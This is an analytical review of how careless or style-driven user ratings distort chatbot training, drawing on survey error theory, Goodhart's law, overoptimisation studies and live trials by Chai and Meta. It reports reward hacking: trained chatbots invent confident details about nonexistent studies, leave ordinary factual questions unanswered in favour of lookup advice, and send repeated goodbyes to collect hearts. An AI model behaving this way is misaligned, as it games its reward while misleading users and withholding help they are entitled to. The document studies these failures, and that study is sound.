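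Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would choose A, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Then

$$P(\text{chooses A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74 per cent of the time, and a user with attentiveness 0.5 chooses it 62 per cent of the time. Cai and Li's method, like Dawid and Skene's, alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies among users.

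This approach needs a fair amount of data on each person. Suppose half of users are fully attentive and half choose at random. A user who picks A in 35 of 50 comparisons is then about 98 per cent likely to be attentive, while one who picks it in 28 of 50 is only about 3 per cent likely to be. With only five comparisons, a user who picks A four times is about 71 per cent likely to be attentive, which doesn't help much in deciding whether to keep her ratings.

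Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. The researchers kept the 80 per cent of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a language model on their choices. The table shows how often the trained model's replies beat those of the same model before training.

| Models that wrote the replies | $\mu$ | Trained on all users | Trained on filtered users | Filtered by true attentiveness |
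|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and a Llama-based 8B model | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both replies, the filter could not detect careless users from their choices and brought no gain. The last column shows that these users were still harming the training data. A very large gap between the models isn't ideal either, because earlier research suggests that training can suffer when the rejected replies are far too weak. A live product would also have to show its users replies from a model known to be worse.

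The choices alone aren't enough to estimate both $\mu$ and $\eta$. A user who chooses A 60 per cent of the time could be fully attentive ($\eta = 1$) with $\mu = 0.6$, or mostly inattentive ($\eta = 0.2$) with $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons. Cai and Li mostly assume that $\mu$ is the same for every user, although grouping users by what they ask about could relax this assumption.

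They also treat each user's attentiveness as fixed, while acknowledging that people may read long replies less carefully than ones with an obvious right answer. Letting attentiveness vary between ratings would fit satisficing theory better and allow a developer to discard individual ratings instead of whole users.

The simulated careless users chose at random, so the experiment tested the filter only on random error. Real users also take shortcuts that favour one kind of reply. If the stronger model writes longer and more confident replies, a user who always picks the longer one without reading either would look highly attentive. A user who read both and preferred the weaker model's short, plain answers would look careless, and the filter would discard her choices.

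## Survey error models when a system is trained on the answers

A developer who cannot identify careless clicks can still work out how they affect the results. Survey researchers have a standard model for this, borrowed from psychological testing. The same algebra shows that a large share of careless clicks may do little harm to training, while a mild preference for the wrong thing can do a great deal of harm if most users share it.

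### True scores and random error

Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. The variance of the observed scores is therefore the variance of the true scores plus that of the errors, and reliability is the share that comes from the true scores:

$$\rho_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

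If residents' true satisfaction with the buses has a variance of 3 and the errors have a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.75.

Nobody observes the true scores, but researchers can estimate reliability by asking people the same question twice. When the errors in the two answers are independent, only the true score makes the answers rise and fall together, so the correlation between them equals the reliability. The estimate will be too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it, and too low if they change their minds in between.

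Random error also hides relationships. For two measures $X$ and $Y$,

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Suppose satisfaction with the buses truly correlates at 0.6 with satisfaction with the council. If the two sets of answers have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the measured correlation will be about 0.38. A researcher who knows the reliabilities can correct for this, and she can also average several questions on the same subject. The average of four questions has a reliability of 0.8 if each question has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent.

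Repeating a question can't reveal an error that people make both times, such as a generous rater's high baseline. Saris and colleagues also changed the question's format, which can expose some of these errors. Suppose the answers to a question correlate at 0.80 when it is repeated, but only at 0.56 with answers to a question on the same topic in another format. The drop comes from habits of answering that are tied to the format, and dividing 0.56 by 0.80 gives a validity of 0.70.

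Even this design misses errors that every format shares. A user who likes confident prose will probably give it a thumbs up, rate it five stars and choose it over another reply, so all three measures would agree. Detecting that error requires a measure that doesn't depend on her impression, such as whether the database query returned the right rows.

### Random clicks and automatic thumbs up

Let $q$ be the chance that a careful user would give a reply a thumbs up, and suppose that a share $e$ of clicks come out the wrong way round at random. If a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, the expected reward is

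$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e = (1-2e)\,q + e$$

The better reply still has the higher expected reward as long as $e$ is below 0.5. For even 30 per cent of clicks to be flipped ($e = 0.3$), 60 per cent of users would have to click at random, because random clicks are right half the time.

Users who give every response a thumbs up also don't change how responses rank. If they make up a share $a$ of raters, the expected reward is $(1-a)q + a$, which still increases with $q$, the expected reward from the other raters.

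| Share of thumbs up | Reply A | Reply B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone careful | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 30% of clicks flipped at random | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 30% of users always click up | 86% | 72% | 14 points |

The number of ratings needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. Random flipping multiplies the gap by $1-2e$, so a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many ratings, or 6.25 times as many at $e=0.3$ and 100 times as many at $e=0.45$. If 30 per cent of ratings are instead automatic thumbs up, the developer needs about twice as many.

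Random flipping makes ratings less informative, but this may matter less than it seems. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick good replies. The best reply quality the models could achieve grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If random flipping made 300,000 ratings only as informative as 48,000 clean ones, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would fall by about 8 per cent.

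Another version of the experiment used noisy labels, 33.6 per cent of which differed from the correct ones, and quality grew along the same kind of curve. The labelling errors fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm. Careless users also mislabel pairs in which one option is clearly better, so their errors would do more damage.

The algebra is reassuring only if careless clicks are equally common for every reply. Suppose everyone reads short replies, but 30 per cent of users give long ones a thumbs up without reading them. A long reply that would satisfy 60 per cent of careful readers then gets a thumbs up from 72 per cent of users, and beats a short reply that satisfies 70 per cent.

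Casper and colleagues say better methods can reduce simple mistakes that raters make from a lack of time or care, but they class the misleading of raters as a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Careless ratings of the long reply fall between the two categories, because nobody misled the users but their errors all go in the same direction. Casper and colleagues also note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators, for example when many come to prefer evasive replies.

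### Judging replies by style

Now consider users who read every reply but judge it partly by cheap cues such as length, tone or confidence. Let $T$ be the quality of a reply and $S$ a score for its style, and let the reward be

$$R = T + 0.5S$$

Suppose the style itself makes users worse off, because padding takes time to read and a confident tone hides doubts they need to know about. Their benefit is

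$$B = T - 0.5S$$

Among the replies the chatbot writes today, $T$ and $S$ are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. $R$ therefore has a variance of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ and a correlation with quality of $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$. The squared correlation is 0.80, similar to that of the better questions in Saris and colleagues' experiments.

Selecting replies whose reward is one standard deviation above average changes the benefit by

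$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B,R)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}} = \frac{1-0.25}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 0.67$$

Users gain, but by less than the increase in reward. But it is probably easier to make a chatbot much more flattering or long-winded than much more knowledgeable. Suppose training can vary style three times as widely, so that $S$ has a standard deviation of 3. The variance of $R$ rises to 3.25, and the same selection changes the benefit by $(1-2.25)/\sqrt{3.25} \approx -0.69$.

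| | Style varies as much as quality | Style varies three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with quality | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| *Effect of selecting one standard deviation on reward* | | |
| Reward | +1.12 | +1.80 |
| Quality | +0.89 | +0.55 |
| Style | +0.45 | +2.50 |
| Benefit to users | +0.67 | −0.69 |

The users are the same in both columns and give style the same weight. Quality rises in both, but in the second column style rises so much faster that users end up worse off. This starts to happen when style varies twice as widely as quality. A validity study done before training would have found the correlation of 0.89 but not these effects of training, however many people took part.

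### Survey assumptions that fail in training

The classical model relies on conditions that a pollster can usually take for granted and a developer can't.

| Assumption | A survey about buses | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The thing rated does not react to the answers | The buses run as before while residents fill in the form | The chatbot shifts towards whatever scored well |
| Errors are unrelated to the thing rated | A rainy week lowers the marks for every route | Some kinds of reply attract more generous mistakes than others |
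| The question keeps its meaning | "Satisfied" means much the same in May as in June | A thumbs up may reward thoroughness while replies vary in length, and something else once they are all long |
| The population stays fixed | The same residents judge the same routes | New kinds of reply appear, and dissatisfied users leave |

The style example breaks the second assumption. In the form of the classical equation, the reward is $T + 0.5S = (T - 0.5S) + S$, which is the benefit plus an error of $S$. The correlation between that error and the benefit is −0.45 before training. It is −0.83 when style varies three times as widely, so high rewards increasingly go to replies that serve users poorly.

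Training on ratings can also make a trait more common even if no rater likes it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that the model being trained writes the replies that people judge, and that a recorded preference shows which reply the rater chose but not why. If the model's better replies happen to share an irrelevant trait, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the trait too. In their experiments, training made the trait more common even though raters did not prefer it for its own sake.

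*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates a change in the population with a simulated motorway, where a few automated cars influence the traffic around them. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible measure. When the researchers trained the automated cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the entry ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind the blockage waited. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this problem did not appear in data on their behaviour.

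### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes this remark in discussing how to give machines goals. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of it, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

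- Regressional: the measure differs from the goal, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky errors. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get some who are tall but play badly.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it, as with speed on the motorway.
- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. Users may thank a chatbot after good replies, yet a reply that invites thanks is no better for it.
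- Adversarial: someone games the measure, as trolls do when they rate bad replies highly.

Random clicks cause the regressional form, which is mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the quality to expect from a reply with a given reward $x$. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the average quality is $\mu$, the answer is

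$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid X=x] = \mu + \rho_X\,(x-\mu)$$

The multiplier is the reliability from classical test theory. With a reliability of 0.75, a reply that scores two points above average is expected to be 1.5 points better than average. Under this model, raising the reward always raises quality, but by less than the score rises. But when Gao and colleagues optimised hard against a reward model, quality eventually fell, so errors of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation.

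An alternative error model assumes that errors are rare but very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error, and finds that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model does not rule out this kind of failure, because with such errors a model can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the starting model and being no more useful.

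The worst case looks avoidable for thumbs and hearts. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of extreme scores in the two reward models they tested, and they note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. The predicted probability of a heart is bounded because it can't exceed 1. But their proof that training does well under milder errors also requires the errors to be independent of usefulness, which they acknowledge seems not to hold in practice. In the style example, every distribution is normal and there are no extreme errors, but users still end up worse off.

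A bounded reward can also give a rare bad reply the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a chatbot has three possible replies to a prompt. Two of them appear 49 per cent of the time each and have a true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 per cent of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The reward ranks the two common replies correctly, so it looks sound before training, but a spurious feature gives the third reply the highest reward. Average acceptability starts at 0.74, and training hard enough on this reward would lower it towards 0.4.

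### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of the user. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained chatbots to score well on those smaller models.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained chatbot and the starting one, the same measure of distance that appears in the standard training objective. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

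$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ the growing effect of errors. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline with these methods and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

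More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues trained small chatbots against two reward models, one built on the Qwen language model and the other on Llama (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026). By the end of training, between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Neither reward model could check facts, but they favoured different kinds of answer, and the chatbots earned the excess reward by learning to give the kind their own reward model favoured.

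The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to answers with confident details. Chatbots trained with it invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time when asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, compared with 83 and 95 per cent for the two starting models. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Chatbots trained with it left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

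Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion did not grow in any of the runs. The two reward models neither penalised nor rewarded it. This suggests that training amplifies an error only if the error raises the score, and that an error that doesn't affect the score stays about as common as it was. Users who enjoy agreement would be a different case, since they would rate it higher.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest test of how long a check made before training stays valid, in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They changed how much a reward model valued headings, lists and closing summaries, and forecast the effects before training. Their method assumes that any property of a reply will change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured among replies to the same prompt. The method correctly predicted the direction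 of all 20 changes in headings, lists and closing summaries for which the forecast was consistent across starting models.

They also ranked six altered reward models by how much reward each would produce without matching quality. This forecast had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual order after 20 to 30 training steps but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200, when the order had largely reversed. In the style example, the covariance between benefit and reward similarly falls from 0.75 to −1.25 as style varies more widely, so a forecast made at the start would have the wrong sign by the end.

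The reversal did not occur in every case. When the researchers replaced the reward model with three better ones, trained on more data, the forecast order still held at step 200. The forecasts failed mainly when an edit had made headings less valuable, and the chatbot then moved unusually far from its starting point. That distance may matter more than the length of training, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, and a follow-up experiment only partly supported it.

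### Limits on movement and fresh ratings as a defence

Developers can reasonably reply that they limit how far a chatbot moves from the version people rated, and that they can collect new ratings as it changes. If the reward tracks quality near the starting point, the limit keeps training where that holds, and new ratings extend the region.

Laidlaw and colleagues put the first part of this reply on a firm footing. Let $r$ be the correlation between reward and true benefit for the starting model's replies. If training raises the average reward by $g$ standard deviations, then

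$$\text{gain in benefit} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where the gain is also in standard deviations. The term $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the model has moved and rises steeply when it produces replies that used to be rare.

In the style example, reward and benefit start with a correlation of 0.6. Suppose training only reweights the replies the chatbot already writes, so that the bell curve of rewards shifts up by $g$ and $\chi^2 = e^{g^2}-1$. For $g=0.5$, the bound guarantees that benefit rises by at least 0.12 standard deviations, and the actual rise is 0.30. Once $g$ is just above 0.9, the bound no longer guarantees any rise. At $g=2$, it allows benefit to fall by more than six standard deviations.

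The limit also worked in their chatbot experiment, where a large reward model again stood in for true quality. Training without a limit lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The limit helped mostly by preventing the large drop, since the gains over the starting model were small.

Wang, Du and colleagues likewise found that quality levelled off under a normal KL penalty, though the reward kept climbing. This is much better than the collapse Gao and colleagues saw without a penalty. But in Gao and colleagues' own tests, the penalty only limited the damage, as stopping training early would. It did not produce a better chatbot for a given distance from the starting model.

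How tight the limit has to be depends on the data. Aouad and colleagues' full formula makes the achievable gain proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Raising $K$ beyond about $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons only raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, five hundred times the data justifies moving about twice as far. The researchers tested the part about data by selecting or reweighting existing replies and have yet to test it by training a chatbot.

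A limit on KL divergence that is loose enough to be useful may still be too loose to control style. Tripling the spread of style in the worked example requires a divergence of at least 2.9 nats, and Wang, Du and colleagues tracked their chatbots up to 64 nats.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preferences on the latest chatbot's replies, retraining the reward model and training the chatbot again. After one round, training the chatbot far enough from its starting point brought its gold reward below zero. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed positive at the same distance. Keeping the data from every round worked best.

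Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original model was the safest choice, because chatbots that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when training continued from them. A company that builds each release on the last one may therefore retain earlier overoptimisation even if its ratings are new.

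More data and regular checks also helped in experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues. When they picked the best of 64 replies, 42 per cent of the reward gain came without a matching gain in quality for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, but only 17 per cent for those trained on 80,000. They also checked random replies against the gold reward during training and penalised those that had scored too well. Without checks, judges preferred the trained chatbot's replies to the starting model's 67 per cent of the time. Mild penalties on a fifth of replies raised this to 71 per cent, but rare, severe penalties barely helped.

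Fresh data helped less in Hahm and colleagues' tests, where an unwanted trait was correlated with quality in the model's own replies. Repeated rounds did not fully remove the trait without making the replies worse. New ratings of the same model contain the same correlation, so they can't show whether people were choosing the trait or the quality.

These experiments make the defence look better than it is, because a gold reward model played the user. Its judgements were correct by definition, so the only errors came from the smaller model's imitation of them, which fresh judgements can correct. With real users, fresh ratings also repeat any preference for style that the old ones had. With unlimited fresh ratings, the reward model in the worked example would learn $R = T + 0.5S$ exactly, but training on its predictions could still leave users worse off.

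## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions

Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in quality during training because a large reward model stood in for users and gave every reply a true score. A company with a live product has no such score. It can see its reward model's predictions and users' reactions, but it has to judge the replies' quality by other means.

Training on users' reactions can therefore go wrong in two ways. In a prediction gap, the reward model stops predicting how users react, so the reward keeps rising while hearts or thumbs up do not. Developers can detect this in a live trial by counting the reactions. In a quality gap, users react as the model predicts, but the replies are no better than before, or are worse. Counting reactions can't reveal this problem, because the trial would look like a success.

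### Chai's trials with stars, retries and longer chats

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports early trials on Chai, an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers left the chatbot itself unchanged. It wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and a small reward model chose which one to show. They trained different reward models on different signals: whether the user kept talking, whether she pressed a button to get a new reply, and how many stars she gave.

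The app asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3 per cent of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made conversations only 1.2 per cent longer, which was within the margin of error. Models trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars made conversations 8.7 and 9.8 per cent longer, respectively. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones.

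Response styles may explain this. If many people give four stars unless something goes wrong, the choice between three and four reflects the rater's habits more than the reply's quality, while one or two stars probably indicate a real fault. The study did not follow individual raters, so it can't confirm this.

Behavioural signals had larger effects, but what worked best differed between signals. In a 30-day trial, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model.

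| The reward model predicted that the user would | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three approaches, choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but retained the fewest users. Someone who measured only conversation length would have picked the worst of the three for retention. Neither measure shows whether the conversations did people any good, and the study did not address that question.

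### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues went further and changed the chatbot's own training. They chose the heart over Meta AI's other reactions because it had the strongest positive link with whether new users stayed. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on that first day, but contented users may simply be more likely both to press hearts and to come back.

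The team tested the reward model in two ways before using it to train the chatbot. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the reply with a heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. The team also ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users had tried it. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the result could not show whether the predictions would stay accurate after such training.

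The lack of paired replies did not seem to be a serious obstacle either. Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was about 3 per cent less accurate at choosing between replies than one trained on the pairs. But the labels still came from annotators' judgements. Ratings of single replies by the public are harder to interpret, because some users rate generously and users choose when to rate, and the test did not include these effects.

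The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the average predicted chance of a heart | | +18% | +33% |
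| Actual change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model still predicted reactions fairly well after the chatbot had trained on it. Both predictions fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gain, which are about 1 to 19 per cent for the moderate version and 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the moderate version's gain could be close to zero.

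A 28 per cent rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. That is an increase of 0.028 percentage points, while the link with retention was for an increase of ten percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02 per cent.

### More hearts, more goodbyes

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The chatbot also began to end conversations. When one user said hello, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish.

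Han and colleagues reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat itself in this way. But the moderate version's goodbyes nearly tripled, and its questions fell by as much. A developer who looks only for absurd transcripts will notice such changes late.

Goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart. If that held in the trial, adding two goodbyes per hundred messages would raise hearts by about 2 per cent. Most of the other 26 points probably came from the warmer tone, since the length of replies hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where people may well want warmth.

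The fall in helpfulness is better evidence of a quality gap. Han and colleagues report a fall of 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the aggressive version's 0.25-point deficit means that annotators would choose the baseline's reply over its own about 56 per cent of the time. The moderate version's deficit is 0.07 points, which means they would choose the baseline's reply about 52 per cent of the time. These average losses are modest, but losses on some prompts may be larger.

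The hearts may not have caused all of this loss. Han and colleagues point out that devoting a larger share of training to hearts leaves less for helpfulness, so the chatbot could have become less helpful even if hearts had no bias against helpful replies. Their helpfulness score is also another reward model's prediction of annotators' judgments. Still, the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy. Its training data did include hearts that users gave to factual answers they believed were correct. Users may have been unable to spot the errors, or the reward model may have been too small to learn what users knew.

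The pattern with goodbyes most resembles the survey error of selection in who responds and when. A goodbye can go with a heart without improving the conversation, as with the warm farewell in the earlier example of replies A and B. The match isn't complete, because Han and colleagues did not ask users who left no heart whether they were satisfied. Some farewells may follow conversations that went better. Users may also press a heart out of politeness, in return for kind words, but the trial did not test that.

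Han and colleagues concluded that developers can use the heart model to screen new versions, as long as they also check helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Used alone, it would mainly reward a positive tone. They limited the damage by trying several weights and judged 0.1 a reasonable balance.

### When users bring different questions to each version

A trial like Meta's compares versions on the conversations each one has. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, shows why this can favour the worse model. Users learn from a chatbot's replies what it can do and change what they ask next, so each version is soon tested on different tasks.

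In Li's example, 100 users of each model ask for help with a routine email. Users who get an excellent draft bring a difficult email next, those who get a merely usable one bring another routine email, and those who get a useless one leave. Both models produce a draft that is at least usable 90 per cent of the time, but the new model's drafts are excellent far more often. In the second round, the new model's remaining users therefore bring 80 difficult emails and 10 routine ones, while the old model's bring 10 difficult and 80 routine.

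| Usable drafts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second round as a whole | 83% | 72% |

The new model is at least as good on both tasks but scores 11 points lower overall. Write $\pi_k$ for the share of requests that are of type $k$ and $s_k$ for the success rate on them, with a superscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The difference between the live results is then

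$$\sum_k \pi^0_k\,(s^1_k - s^0_k) \;+\; \sum_k (\pi^1_k - \pi^0_k)\,s^1_k$$

The first sum shows that the new model is 4.4 points better on the old model's requests. The second shows that the change in requests caused a loss of 15.6 points.

The same effect could make a chatbot trained on hearts look better than it is. If a warmer chatbot draws people into emotional conversations, where hearts are common, its rate of hearts will rise even if no reply pleases people more. Meta's breakdown by use partly addresses this concern, because a shift from coding to companionship can't raise the rate within companionship. But people could still have changed what they discussed within each category. Li's example is invented, so it shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

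### Why Meta kept thumbs out of direct training for its social characters

Meta has a second product in which users create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind it. They tested the last eight on the public in seven-day trials between August 2024 and April 2025. They measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much people used them if they used them at all).

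The main reward came from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs up, thumbs down, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the models' scores for thumbs up and for continuing agreed well with the annotators' preferences. Even so, Nie and colleagues judged these models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

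| What the team observed | Nearest survey error | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Users give no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but give one to the final answer | Nonresponse that depends on the reply | Close: a useful question goes unmarked because of its place in the conversation |
| Users tend to rate at the end, when thanks and flattery are common | Selection in when people respond | Close for the timing, but only plausible for politeness |
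| The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs greatly between topics, such as romantic role play and image generation | Different baselines among raters | Plausible: the topics may differ in their raters, their replies or both |
| The reward model relies on the mood of earlier turns instead of the latest reply | Carry-over from earlier questions | Partial: the model may misread a rating that the user meant for the whole conversation |

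The first problem led the thumbs model to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Training on hearts had similarly made Meta AI ask fewer questions. In both products, a question that helps the user get a better answer later tends to get no reward when the chatbot asks it.

The third problem can also make a reward model look better than it is. If users mostly give romantic role play a thumbs up, a model can predict many ratings just by recognising the topic. It may then score well on a test that mixes topics, even though it has learned little about which of two romantic replies is better.

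Nie and colleagues still found a use for these signals. Their system generated several replies to real users' messages, ranked them partly by their scores for thumbs up and for continuing the conversation, and kept the best as examples for the next round of training. Choosing among replies that existing models already write limits how far training can push the chatbot towards higher scores.

### Version 12 and the limits of its reward model

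The team's clearest failure was version 12, in November 2024. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations, the highest figure for any version. But in the live trial, breadth of engagement hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

| Version | Reward-model wins on users' conversations | Reward-model wins on internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
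|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues blame overoptimisation. They think the chatbot had begun to produce replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably, and had fitted the user conversations in its training data too closely. They decided to keep future win rates below 65 per cent, ideally around 60, and to treat a large difference between the two columns of win rates as a warning.

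The cap has weak support. Version 14 exceeded it, at 68.1 per cent, and was one of the most successful releases. Version 11 was also above it. The difference between the columns separates version 12 from the others much better. It is 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and under 6 for the rest. But there was only one failure, so any rule that fits it could do so by coincidence.

Version 12 is the closest of these cases to a prediction gap, but it isn't a pure one, because the 70.7 per cent figure came from the model of annotators' preferences, not the model of users' thumbs ratings, and the outcome was engagement, not ratings. The reward model may have stopped predicting what annotators would choose, or annotators may have started to prefer replies that did not keep users engaged. New human comparisons could have distinguished between these explanations, but Nie and colleagues report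 them only up to version 7.

Other results make the first explanation plausible. A preference model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on about 73 per cent of September's pairs but only 57 per cent of October's. Where annotators chatted with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 61 to 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. After the team added October's data, a new model raised the two October figures to 72 and 64 per cent respectively. A check made in September would therefore have been a poor guide to the model's usefulness a few weeks later.

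Training on recent conversations also helped. In one live trial, the team trained two copies of the same starting model, one on messages sent to the latest version and the other on messages sent to older versions. Users engaged more with the first copy, by 10.6 per cent in depth and 1.6 per cent in breadth. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that fresh judgements delay overoptimisation, although they used a gold reward model and this trial used real users.

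Removing an error from the reward doesn't always stop a chatbot from amplifying it. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis before the reward model scored a reply, so the score could not favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributes the rise to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages. This problem has no close counterpart in surveys, because a questionnaire doesn't imitate its respondents.

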